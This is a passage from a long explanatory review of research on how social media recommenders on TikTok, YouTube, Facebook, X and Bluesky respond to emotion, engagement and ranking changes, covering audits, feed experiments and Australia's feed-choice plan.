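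The accounts that treated every video alike also provide a check on the feedback model. With equal response rates and no exploration, the model predicts no change, but the share of sensitive content in these accounts' feeds fell by half, from a starting level of about a third of videos. The version with exploration predicts such a fall, because an account that has just searched for a topic starts with an unusually large amount of it, and its feed moves back towards the general pool unless the account keeps responding to that topic more than to others.

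In Jamie and colleagues' study, however, the accounts that lingered on mental health videos also skipped everything else. For a recommender that learns from seconds watched, a skip may simply be a very short view. Separating the effects of lingering and skipping would require a group of accounts that lingered on a topic but watched everything else for a normal length of time.

On YouTube Shorts, the results of Dagtas and colleagues suggest that watch time matters when an account watches some videos for longer than others.

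Viewing a long YouTube video may affect later recommendations even if the video never plays. Habib and Nithyanand added videos to their accounts' histories without playing them, and those histories still affected later suggestions. The test by Chandio and colleagues was too small to settle whether playing more of each video has a further effect. Neither result shows how likes or subscriptions affect recommendations. Habib and Nithyanand's accounts did not like any videos, and the browsers in the Shorts audits were not logged in, so they could not like videos or subscribe to channels.

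## Do recommenders respond to emotion itself?

Nobody outside the platforms has shown that a major recommender ranks a post higher just because it sounds angry, sad or joyful. In the most direct test, a TikTok account liked sad videos regardless of their subject. The test found no effect, but it was too small to rule one out. Facebook gave emotional reactions their own weights. X's 2025 code contains a label that may describe a post's mood, but this interpretation is a guess.

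### Three ways tone could affect ranking

Suppose a city closes its library on Sundays. One resident posts the new opening hours, and another posts a furious complaint containing the same facts. The complaint could rank higher for any of these reasons:

- Software classifies the complaint as angry, and the ranking system uses that label as an input.
- Readers click an angry emoji, and the ranking formula gives that emoji its own weight.
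- The complaint gets more replies, or the people who engage with it also engage with similar complaints. The recommender then favours it without any information about its tone.

Timing would help to distinguish these explanations. If a platform consistently showed such complaints to more strangers before anyone had responded, its software must have used something in the posts themselves. Researchers would need many pairs of posts from similar accounts to test this. To test the effect of the emoji, they could give matched posts the same number of reactions, angry on one and loving on the other. If tone matters only through engagement or topic, its effect should disappear among posts with the same subject, audience and predicted engagement.

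However, a recommender can respond to tone as part of predicting engagement. A model that processes text may learn that angry wording leads to replies and score the complaint highly for that reason. Changing only the wording would then change the score, even though the model's designers had not programmed it to favour anger.

Lists of recommendations can't show whether an algorithm responds to emotion itself or to the engagement that accompanies it. Dagtas and colleagues acknowledge that the two can be intertwined in YouTube's recommendations, but conclude that the algorithm favors videos that bring joy. In Habib and Nithyanand's audit, even a preference for the letter "h" slightly changed what YouTube recommended.

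X probably doesn't give hostile language a fixed bonus, because that should have increased toxic posts for all the agents that Morosini and colleagues ran, and the increase appeared only for the left-leaning ones.

### How AutoLike works

Hieu Le and three colleagues at the University of California designed *AutoLike*, published in February 2025, to find which actions bring an account more of a chosen kind of video. It learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

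The program gives each video two scores from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The topic score is 1 for a video closely related to the chosen topic. The sentiment score is 0 for a happy video and 1 for a sad one. Together, the two scores are the "state". The program then chooses an "action", which can be skipping, watching, liking, bookmarking or reposting the video. The next video that TikTok shows determines the reward:

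$$\text{reward} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance between the next video and the goal}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The largest possible distance is $\sqrt{2}$, so the reward is always between 0 and 1. If the goal is sad videos about mental health, the target scores are (1, 1). A video about grief that scores (0.9, 0.8) gets a reward of 0.84. A sad video about the weather at (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.36, and a happy cat video at (0.1, 0.1) gets 0.1.

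After each step, the program updates its estimate $Q$ of the total reward it can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next video's state, $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. If liking videos about grief usually brings more of them, the estimate for liking rises and the program likes them more often. It can also occasionally try a random action, in case another works better.

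The researchers did not run this learning version on TikTok. They estimated that 1,000 videos would take at least eight hours, and the program needed thousands for each topic and setting. TikTok also sometimes stopped accounts from watching more videos. So the researchers used a fixed rule of liking a video if the software was more than 50% confident that it matched the goal, and skipping it otherwise. For runs that combined a topic with sadness, they raised the threshold to 60%. Because the rule was fixed, the experiments can't show which of the five actions works best.

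Before each run, the researchers refreshed the feed and reset the phone's identifiers to make TikTok treat the account as new. The run lasted at least 100 videos and continued until the account had liked four of the last ten. The account then skipped 50 more videos so the researchers could see whether matching ones kept coming. As a control, they scrolled through 200 videos without liking any. They used this same feed for every comparison, relabelling its videos for each topic.

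### Topic had an effect, but sadness alone did not

| What the account liked | Result compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Pets | 3 times as many pet videos |
| Sports | 2 times as many sports videos |
| Sad videos on any topic | No discernible difference |
| Sad videos on a chosen topic | 1.5 to 2 times as many videos matching both |

For the goals that combined sadness with a topic, the researchers also counted sad videos on any topic. The "Sad Pets" account received 1.4 times as many as the control, and the "Sad Cats" account received 2.2 times as many. The account that sought sad mental health videos had received twice as many as the control when it reached its goal, after about 125 videos. It skipped every video after that, but by the end of the run it had received three times as many as the control.

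The researchers suggest that TikTok prioritizes topics over sentiment. This would be consistent with a recommender that groups videos by subject or audience. Such a recommender would link several likes for videos about dying pets to one group, but would spread likes for videos about a dying pet, a lost football match and a breakup across three.

The higher figure for "Sad Cats" may be due to the subject, or to cats being a narrower topic than pets. It doesn't show that TikTok detected sadness, because there was no comparison account that liked cat videos regardless of mood. If cat videos are sadder than the average video, liking any of them would lead to more sad recommendations. For pets, the researchers could compare the share of pet videos that were sad in the "Pets" and "Sad Pets" runs. The two runs used different confidence thresholds, but this would still test whether TikTok responds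 to tone better than comparing either run with an account that liked nothing.

The result for sadness alone is weak evidence that TikTok ignores tone, mainly because the labels were poor. The software labelled each video using its description and a transcript of its audio. In a test on 126 hand-labelled videos, it recognised 88% of the negative ones but also classified 34% of the positive ones as negative. If the same rates applied to a feed in which 20% of videos were sad, the software would label 45% of the feed as sad (0.88 × 20% + 0.34 × 80%), and about six in ten of the videos that the account liked would not be sad. Even if TikTok then doubled the true share to 40%, the measured share would rise only to 56%.

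That test also counted anger, yelling and violence as negative, so it doesn't show how well the software identified sadness. And each condition had only one account, which matters especially on TikTok, where Mosnar and colleagues had trouble reproducing earlier audits.

A stronger test would use many accounts that liked videos on the same mix of unrelated subjects, half choosing sad videos and half cheerful ones. If the accounts that liked sad videos then received more sad videos on subjects neither group had liked, TikTok would have to be using something related to tone.

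### Facebook's emoji reactions

In 2016, Facebook added five reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used internal documents to report that, from 2017, Facebook counted each reaction five times as much as a like when ranking posts. Facebook reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people more engaged.

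The formula rewarded strong reactions, but it gave "love" the same weight as "angry". Headlines emphasised anger, which is why Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the original headline. As a simplified example, suppose only likes and reactions count, and two posts have 60 likes each. One also has 20 "angry" reactions and the other has 20 "love" reactions. Both score 60 + 20 × 5 = 160, while a post with 80 likes and no reactions scores 80.

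The weighting could still have increased anger in feeds if divisive posts drew more reactions. One employee warned that it could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", quoted in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

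In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. With these weights, the post with angry reactions in the example above would score 60 and the one with loving reactions would score 100. Facebook's formula began treating emotions differently because the company wanted to reduce the influence of anger.

Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This is good evidence that the weight of a sentiment signal can affect what people see. But these findings don't measure how much angry content remained, and angry posts could still gain from comments and shares.

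The "angry" reaction also reflects what readers feel rather than what the post expresses. If a formula gives it no weight, readers' anger at a calm report about a polluted river doesn't count.

### Can rankers built on language models read tone?

Researchers have used language models to classify the tone of posts in audits, but it is much less clear whether platforms do the same when ranking posts. In October 2025, Elon Musk said that X would use its language model, Grok, to "literally read every post" (quoted in Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works*). This could mean detecting emotion, but it could also mean identifying topics or spam.

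The code that X released in September 2025 contains one possible mood label. Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok can attach 13 annotations to each post. Most have fairly clear names, for things such as gore, spam, violence, topic and political leaning. One is called the "sunny score", and the release does not define it. The name suggests cheerfulness, but Bekavac and Mayer warn that a label's name is weak evidence of what it measures, citing a "safety blocklist" in Meta's AI agent Muse that included the websites of the BBC and the *New York Times*.

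As a group, the annotations feed into four filters (gore, adult content, spam and violence), the ranking model's inputs, and a factor that adjusts the score afterwards. The release does not show whether, or how strongly, the sunny score affects ranking. The annotation system is off by default in the public code, but X can change that setting in production.

X's newer ranker seems less able to detect tone than its description as "Grok-based" suggests. According to X's notes to the May 2026 release, its architecture comes from the language model Grok-1, but it predicts actions from a user's engagement history. Mintlify's *Hash-based Embeddings* explains that the system converts the ID numbers of users, posts and authors, which contain no words, into vectors. A model that relies on IDs could still rank angry posts higher by learning who replies to them.

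A separate service called Grox processes the content of posts. X says it classifies spam, post categories and rule violations. BestHub's *Inside X’s New For‑You Recommendation Pipeline* also describes a part of Grox that turns a post's text and images into a vector. Such a vector could capture tone without a field called "anger" or "joy", but any claim that X uses it to rank posts by emotion is speculation.

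X's August 2026 code predicts about sixty user responses. The ones named in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* are all behaviours, not emotions. Anger can still affect the ranking if it makes people more likely to reply, but X would be responding to the predicted reply.

Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said people can now run the ranker themselves. Researchers could use it to test some of this directly, by comparing the scores of posts that differ only in tone for the same simulated viewer. If the ranker receives only IDs, the wording can't affect the score, and researchers would need to test the content vectors and annotations instead.

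TikTok has disclosed a system that could favour emotional videos without labelling emotions. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), by two TikTok teams, describes a method TikTok has deployed to find candidate videos for one category of content. The method is unrelated to the platform X. It represents each video as a point in a space where similar videos are close together. It uses the videos a person has interacted with to predict a region of that space, then a point within it, and retrieves the videos nearest to that point.

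If videos of grieving pet owners are close together, someone who likes several of them will probably get more. Someone who likes sad videos on scattered subjects may instead get a mixture of those subjects. This would match the *AutoLike* results, but the link is an inference. TikTok's report came out more than a year later, and its online tests measured engagement, not emotion. Engagement with the category rose by about 4.1%, and general engagement by about 0.01%.

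Meta may be moving in a similar direction. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It is unclear from this quote whether tone will be an input. To find out whether any platform uses tone, auditors would need the prompts that produce its content labels, the accuracy of each label and the settings that determine how the labels affect ranking.

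## What happens to the mix when the ranking is changed?

In an experiment on Bluesky, a feed ranked by engagement showed 57.3% more political posts than a chronological one after the 2024 US election. The researchers built both feeds, so they knew exactly how each one selected posts.

Someone who controls the ranking can change one rule, randomly assign people to the old and new versions, and attribute any lasting difference to that rule. Auditors of X can't do this, so they can only measure the combined effect of its model, pool of posts and filters. X published no randomized comparison when it gave more weight to replies between friends in July 2026.

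### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky is a social network much like X, but it lets anyone build a feed that others can use. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,000 active American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for eight weeks. Depending on when people joined, five or six of those weeks came before the election and two or three after it.

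- The chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- The engagement feed started with the most popular posts of the past day and week, then favoured those similar to posts the participant had engaged with before.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the engagement ranking and adjusted it for political posts. It lowered toxic posts and posts by "superposters", who post more than five times in 24 hours, and raised constructive ones.

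The third feed limited posts from superposters, the most active accounts, and also scored political posts for toxicity. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) quotes Brady as saying that this feed involves no "top-down decision about content itself", but that is true only of the superposter rule. A referee for Brady and colleagues objected that such a feed would reduce hostile content almost mechanically. Because the feed used both methods, the results can't show that limiting the most active accounts would be enough.

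The adjustment can be very small. In a pilot without the superposter rule, the researchers used this score:

$$\text{score} = \ln(\text{likes}) \times \frac{0.965\,T + 1.02\,C}{T + C}$$

Here $T$ is the probability that readers would find the post toxic, and $C$ is the probability that they would find it constructive. One of the researchers' sample posts insults a journalist ($T$ = 0.823, $C$ = 0.146), and another argues for a universal basic income ($T$ = 0.015, $C$ = 0.743). If the insult has 1,000 likes, it scores 6.72. The argument ranks above it with only 750 likes, scoring 6.75.

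In the pilot, 2.9% of all posts were toxic. The share was 4.3% among the top 250 posts ranked by likes and 2.8% among the top 250 ranked by this score. The two rankings differ by only about four toxic posts, so the pilot is weak evidence by itself.

The experiment's chronological feed was also unusual because, according to the study's supplement, it drew on posts sampled from the whole platform, while Bluesky's default feed shows posts from followed accounts. Its mix of posts closely matched that of Bluesky as a whole. Sampling this way largely avoids the problem that Gauthier and colleagues found on X, where people followed accounts they had discovered through the ranking, which also changed their chronological feeds.

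### Before and after the election

Over the whole study, nearly 25% of Bluesky posts were political and 6% were toxic. Almost 16% contained what the researchers call in-group, moral or emotional content, such as praise for one's own party, moral condemnation or an expression of fear. (The 6% doesn't mean that toxicity doubled after the pilot, which counted a post as toxic only if the software was at least 70% confident.)

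The engagement feed exaggerated this mix, and did so much more after the election. A summary of the study on the media scholar Fabio Giglietto's website gives these differences from the chronological feed:

| Content in the engagement feed | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| In-group, moral and emotional content combined | +5.1% | +23.1% |
| Moral outrage | – | +79.2% |
| Political posts | – | +57.3% |

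Northwestern University gives a single figure of roughly 37% for moral outrage and political content in the weeks before the election. Its figure for afterwards, "nearly 80 percent", fits outrage but not political content, so the 37% may also describe only outrage.

Across the two periods, toxic posts were 13% to 17% more common in the engagement feed and posts expressing negative emotion 8% to 15% more common. Posts expressing positive emotion were 2% to 11% less common. A ranker that favours popular posts evidently doesn't always favour positive ones, although the results from YouTube Shorts might suggest that it does.

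Amplification grew here, unlike in the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues. If the combined category had made up 16% of the chronological feed in both periods, it would have risen from 16.8% to 19.7% of the engagement feed, a net drift of 2.9 points. The actual change also depends on how the category's share of the chronological feed changed. Posts giving political opinions became more common in all three feeds after the election, which suggests that people were writing more of them.

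Brady and colleagues describe the election as a shock to the supply of posts, which an engagement ranking then magnifies. That is plausible, because such a ranking draws on the day's most popular posts, and after an election many of those will be about politics. But other things also changed:

- By election day, the ranking had had more than a month to learn from what each participant liked.
- Bluesky was growing extremely fast. Daily posts, likes and follows all rose more than tenfold between August and December 2024.
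- The newcomers were a little angrier. In a sample of 2,862 users, those who had joined since 1 September scored 0.269 for moral outrage, compared with 0.244 for earlier users. Their toxicity was the same.

The growth of Bluesky affected the chronological feed too, so it can't explain the gap between the feeds unless the newcomers also changed which posts became popular. Learning from participants' likes is harder to rule out, because the two groups started only about a week apart and nearly everyone's feed was the same age at the time of the election. A third group starting the day after the election would have seen the same news, but with a ranking that had little history.

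The supplement also plots the mix day by day. Curved trends fitted the daily shares better than straight lines, so the feeds didn't become steadily more political or more hostile over the eight weeks. A curve could fit either a sudden jump on election day or a slower rise and fall, and the split into two periods averages over either pattern.

Asking users whether a platform has become more political is no substitute for recording what it shows them. Before the election, participants with the chronological feed overestimated the political share of Bluesky by about 37 percentage points and the toxic share by about 33. Participants with the engagement feed saw more politics, yet their estimate of the political share was about 3 points lower.

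### How a few people's likes reach everyone

According to the summary on Giglietto's website, only 13.6% of participants ever liked, shared or replied to a toxic post, and the top 5% accounted for 75% of this engagement.

A small group can still have a large effect, because the engagement feed pools everyone's reactions. Suppose 1,000 people see an insulting post, and 50 like it while 950 scroll past. Another 1,000 see a calm post about the same news, and 30 like it. A ranking based on likes puts the insult first and shows it to many more people, most of whom have never liked an insult. Brady and colleagues list likes and comments among the inputs to their ranking, but not skips or viewing time, so the 950 people who scrolled past would not affect it. On TikTok, skipping a video reduces similar recommendations, so the 950 skips might have outweighed the 50 likes.

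Epstein and colleagues proposed that a person's feed on X can become more hostile when they reply to posts they dislike and then get more of them. On Bluesky, by contrast, a person's feed could become more hostile without that person reacting to anything.

The researchers also compared posts by strangers with posts by accounts the participant followed. At the peak, 15.8% of strangers' posts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts by followed accounts, and the gap stayed about the same from week to week. They conclude that popularity across the platform, more than personal history, drives the amplification of toxic content. However, people may avoid following abusive accounts, which would produce the same gap under any ranking. The study did not assign anyone a feed based only on personal history or only on popularity, a comparison that would have settled the question.

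The concentration of toxic engagement was also measured only among the participants, while the popularity signal came from everyone on Bluesky. Toxic engagement may well have been just as concentrated on the rest of the platform, but the 13.6% figure doesn't cover it.

Showing people more divisive content didn't detectably make them engage with more of it. For most kinds of content, the data can rule out only very large changes, such as a doubling or more, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. Brady and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced their engagement with toxic content.

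### A calmer feed that people enjoyed

The diversified feed contained less political content, less outrage and less toxicity than the engagement feed in both periods. Its combined share of in-group, moral and emotional content was about 6% to 7% lower. After the election, that share would still have been roughly 15% above the chronological feed's, so the new rules removed only part of the amplification.

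After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did, although they rated the posts themselves as slightly less enjoyable. The two groups logged in almost equally often each week. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that the results go against the assumption that reducing toxic content must hurt the user experience.

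The enjoyment ratings support this, but the logins don't add much, because the instructions required participants to log in twice a day, which gave even bored people a reason to return. The dropout rates are slightly more informative, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Of those who ever opened their assigned feed, 17.2% of the diversified group failed to complete the study, compared with 19.7% of the engagement group and 21.8% of the chronological group. The study didn't report how long people spent reading, which probably matters more than logins to a company that sells advertising.

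### The limits of a home-made ranking

Bluesky's users lean left, and in early 2024 it had only about 5 million registered accounts. The researchers removed hate speech, spam and sexual content from all three feeds before ranking posts, so a commercial feed with weaker filters could amplify worse material than this experiment could. The engagement ranking was far simpler than X's, which predicts about sixty responses to each post.

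The diversified feed made three changes at once, and they interfered with each other. Although its rules promoted constructive posts, it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed did. When Brady and colleagues looked into this, they found that about 10% of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed amplified. In these two feeds, superposters were also both more constructive and more toxic than other users on average, so ranking their posts lower removed some constructive posts along with toxic ones. The researchers could have measured each rule's effect by testing it on a separate group.

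Some experiments change a single feature. A referee for the Bluesky study pointed to one from Meta's 2020 election research, in which Guess and colleagues found that reshares amplify political news but have no detectable effect on people's beliefs.

The labels also need some caution. When two researchers checked the software that identified posts about social groups, it was right only 62% of the time, on samples where guessing would have scored about 50%. They replaced it with a language model that was right 80% of the time and relabelled every post. But the examples they gave the model came from the same hand-labelled posts they used to test it, so the 80% figure may be too high.

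### Reranking X without X's help

A browser extension can change a commercial feed without the company's cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues used one on X in 2024 and published the experiment in *Science* in 2025. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the weeks after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. A language model identified the most hostile political posts, and the extension changed how prominently they appeared, without deleting any. Making them less visible measurably reduced participants' hostility towards the other party.

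This is a cleaner change than the one on Bluesky, because X's own system still chose the posts and only the position of the hostile ones differed. People also used the reranked feed, whereas nobody used the timeline Milli and colleagues built from readers' stated preferences.

The content mix at the top of the page changes as soon as the extension rearranges it, without any learning by X. A slower change could follow if people stop replying to hostile posts because they no longer see them. X may then predict fewer replies to such posts and select fewer of them. Researchers could test this by recording the order in which X sent the posts, before the extension rearranged them. If the share of hostile posts fell in that record too, people's own replies would be part of the cause.

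### Resets and "not interested" buttons

Users can also try to change their own ranking. Some platforms let them clear what the recommender has learned, and many have a "not interested" button. The feedback model used earlier for engagement signals suggests that these two tools should work very differently.

In that model, with 20% of the feed used for exploration, the angry share rises from 10% and settles at 50%. The table shows what happens next if the user does one of three things.

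| | After one round | After five rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets the feed to 10% but responds as before | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| Responds equally to angry and other posts | 42% | 23% | 10% |
| Clicks "not interested" until angry posts count half as much as others | 29% | 4% | 3% |

The reset changes the mix immediately, but the effect wears off because it clears the recommender's stored history while the user keeps responding in the same way. Responding differently takes longer to change the mix, but the change lasts. These results are calculated from a model rather than measured on a real platform, and real platforms may give a click on "not interested" far more or far less weight than the model does.

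When the TikTok accounts run by Jamie and colleagues stopped favouring mental health videos, the share of those videos fell within a day and then levelled off. However, these accounts were new and had shown interest in the videos for only one day. Someone with years of history might take much longer to see the same change.

### Australia's new choice of feed

A much larger change may be coming in Australia. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that Parliament voted on 25 November for a plan called "My Feed, My Way", with a 12-month transition. Users will be able to set their feeds to open with posts from accounts they follow every time they sign in.

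Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, described Australia's plan as a switch to chronological defaults and a possible trial for other countries. The September bill was weaker. It would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed (Associated Press, 2026, *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out*). Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reported that most experts would have preferred the algorithm to be off unless people asked for it.

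Whether chronological feeds are mandatory or optional matters for research as well as for users. If everyone's feed became chronological on the same day, researchers could compare Australian feeds before and after, using New Zealand as a control for world news. If users can choose, the people who switch will differ from those who don't. Those who switch may already be tired of politics, for example, and so follow fewer political accounts.

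The overall effect could also be too small to detect. If 10% of users switch and the political share of their feeds falls from 30% to 20%, the national average falls by one point, to 29%. Researchers would do better to study the notification. If platforms sent it to randomly chosen users first and to everyone else a few months later, until then the two groups would differ only in whether they had been asked. Dividing the difference in the average political share of their feeds by the difference in the share who had switched would give the effect on people who switched because of the notification. In the example, that is one point divided by 10%, or ten points.

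## How much of the change comes from users, creators, events and platform policy?

On YouTube, people who watch a lot of far-right videos choose more partisan content than the recommender would choose for them. The causes of change over months and years are much harder to separate, because creators, the news and platform rules also change during that time, and ranking may influence what creators post.

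### Bots that copy a person and then stop

A viewing history reflects both what the platform offered and what the person picked. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using bots that first copied a real person's choices and then stopped copying them.

The histories came from a Nielsen panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers selected 125 histories of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist content and 93 from people who watched far-right channels. Far-right histories made up about 1% of the full set, so a random sample of this size would have contained one or two.

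Each test had two phases:

1. Four signed-in bots watched the first 60 videos of the same history, which gave YouTube the same information about all four.
2. One bot, the control, watched the person's next 60 videos. The second always played the top suggestion beside the current video, the third picked at random from the top 30 suggestions, and the fourth picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

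Each video had a partisan score based on its channel. Zero is the centre, positive scores lean right, and the standard deviation is 0.08. The researchers then calculated:

$$\text{user's preference} = \text{score of the person's videos} - \text{score of the bot's videos}$$

In an invented example, if the person's next 60 videos average 0.12 and the bot's average 0.05, the person's own choices account for 0.07.

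The regression estimated a gap of 0.029 for the top suggestion, 0.016 for random suggestions and 0.047 for the homepage, or about 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations. These estimates are intercepts, so unless the researchers centred the other variables, they describe an account with none of the centrist, right-wing or far-right videos that the regression counts. Each far-right video in the first phase added 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap. The comparison between groups is easier to interpret. Bots and centrist users watched similar content, but the further right a user's history was, the more moderate the bots' videos were by comparison.

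The gap hardly changed over the 60 videos of the second phase, so it must have opened almost immediately. This suggests that YouTube's recommendations were already milder than the person's choices when the bots stopped copying those choices.

People who watched several far-right videos in quick succession at the end of the first phase went on to watch more partisan content, but bots that had the same history and then followed recommendations did not. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that such a burst reflects a change in the person's tastes, not an overreaction by the recommender.

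### What "moderating" means here

Hosseinmardi and colleagues say the recommender plays, if anything, a moderating role. That is true compared with the user's own choices, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose YouTube shows a far-right viewer 20 suggestions, four of them far-right, and the viewer always picks one of the four. Everything the viewer watches is then far-right, compared with 20% for a bot that picks at random, so their method would count the other 80 percentage points as the viewer's choice. But if a new account gets no far-right suggestions at all, the 20% comes from personalisation, and without it the viewer would have had to find those videos elsewhere.

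The share attributed to users also includes some of the recommender's past influence. A real person had watched the 60 videos that the control bot copied, and YouTube had probably recommended some of them. If recommendations had changed that person's tastes in earlier years, the method would count that change as the user's own preference.

### How quickly YouTube forgets

In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist user's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the suggestions beside the current video after 30 to 40 centrist ones, whether the far-right history was 30 or 120 videos long. On the homepage, the average score became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos were still appearing after 90. The homepage changed more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

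This supports the feedback model's prediction that users can change their feed by responding differently, at least for suggestions beside a video. It also fits what Brown and colleagues later found, that YouTube prioritises content similar to what the user is watching. Someone who gives up partisan videos might still see a few on the homepage for some time and conclude that YouTube has ignored the change.

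The timing is less certain for real people because the bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days. If YouTube discounts old activity by date as well as by the number of videos watched since, 30 videos spread over a month could have a different effect from 30 watched in an afternoon.

### Who watches extreme channels?

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube and what the site recommended to them. The extension ran between July and December 2020, for a median of 133 days per participant. The researchers used existing expert lists to identify 290 extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as marginalised opinions. The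 alternative list is broad enough to include Joe Rogan, whose channel accounted for 22% of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

A small group of people did most of the viewing, and they tended to have high levels of racial resentment and hostility to women. A 2018 survey had measured these attitudes in many of the participants, so the viewing recorded in 2020 can't have caused them. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Among participants who did not already subscribe to such a channel, only 3% watched one of its videos after YouTube recommended it.

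Subscriptions make it harder to divide responsibility between the user and the platform, because the user chooses to subscribe but YouTube then recommends more from that channel. Chen and colleagues add that the most susceptible people may have found these channels before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender. If so, a study of data from 2020 would not show how these people became loyal subscribers.

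Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an experiment that used people's real accounts but took away their choice of video. In autumn 2020, 527 YouTube users each started from one of 25 assigned videos and took 20 steps, always clicking the suggestion in the same position, such as the third. Conservatives ended up with slightly more conservative suggestions than liberals did, but the two sets overlapped heavily. Fourteen people, or about 3%, reached what the researchers defined as a rabbit hole, where suggestions varied little in ideology and were more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all recommendations.

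Suggestions also moved slightly to the right for users of all political leanings. Brookings suggests that YouTube may favour conservative videos or may have more of them to recommend. The shift could also be regression to the mean. If the 25 starting videos were on average a little to the left of what YouTube usually recommends, suggestions would move right even if the ranking had no political tilt.

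More recent work shows how much consistent choices affect YouTube's suggestions, but it hasn't produced strong evidence that YouTube leads ordinary viewers to extremes. In their 2025 audit, Habib and Nithyanand ran accounts that got angrier suggestions because they kept choosing the angriest video.

### Does ranking change what people post?

Creators can see how their previous posts did. Clementson (2026) argues in a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, that ranking rewards some messages, that people who post learn which ones spread, and that the supply available to everyone gradually changes. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and argues that the audience's effect on producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

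Good evidence supports the first of the argument's three steps. A study of millions of posts by members of Congress found that partisan attacks got far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*.

In the second step, people respond to the reward. In 2021, William Brady and three colleagues reported that Twitter users posted more outrage after their outraged posts had received more likes and shares. Negative feedback can affect tone too. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which users who received downvotes posted more but softened their tone.

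Politicians seem to respond less to engagement than the argument would predict, at least in their choice of issues. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about guns, abortion, race and similar divisive issues got much more engagement than tweets about the economy, health care or education. But candidates mostly discussed the issues voters cared about. Candidates who gained the most engagement from divisive issues were no more likely to raise them, partly because the extra engagement shrank as a candidate returned to the same issues.

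This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that people post more of whatever gets the most likes. It doesn't rule out a change in tone, because a candidate can tweet about health care as often as before but more angrily. Candidates also need votes, which may keep them close to voters' priorities, a restraint that creators who live on advertising revenue don't have.

The third step, a lasting change in the overall supply, is the hardest to test because doing so requires years of posts and a way to separate the effect of ranking from everything else that happened.

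### Anger on X since 2013

*The Rise of Anger* (2026), a Harvard working paper, measures how the supply of political posts on Twitter and X has changed. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of policy-related sentences that expressed anger rose by 35% in voters' tweets and by 72% in tweets by members of Congress. Angry tweets by either group got around 60% more retweets than tweets without emotion.

The size of the rise depends heavily on the sample and method. *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, put the increase at 95% for voters and 102% for a random sample of tweets. Social Media Today reported figures from an earlier draft, in which the angry share rose from 20% to 50%, an increase of 150%. Every version shows an increase, but anyone who quotes a single figure should say which sample and version it comes from.

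Algan and colleagues attribute about 80% of the increase in anger on Twitter to people becoming angrier and 20% to changes in who was posting, such as calm people leaving and angry ones joining. They matched Twitter users to voter records and followed 15,493 of them through 6.4 million tweets. Anger rose by 80% within the same users' tweets, compared with 95% overall.

Twitter's ranked feed and the 2016 presidential election could each help explain why the same people became angrier. The anger rose sharply in 2016 and 2017. Stafford points out in *The better algorithms of our nature* that Twitter made its ranked feed the default in March 2016. Donald Trump won the election that November. According to Social Media Today, the rise began after the election, so the timing fits the election better than the ranking. But if people needed months to learn which posts the ranked feed promoted, its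 effect could have appeared at the same time.

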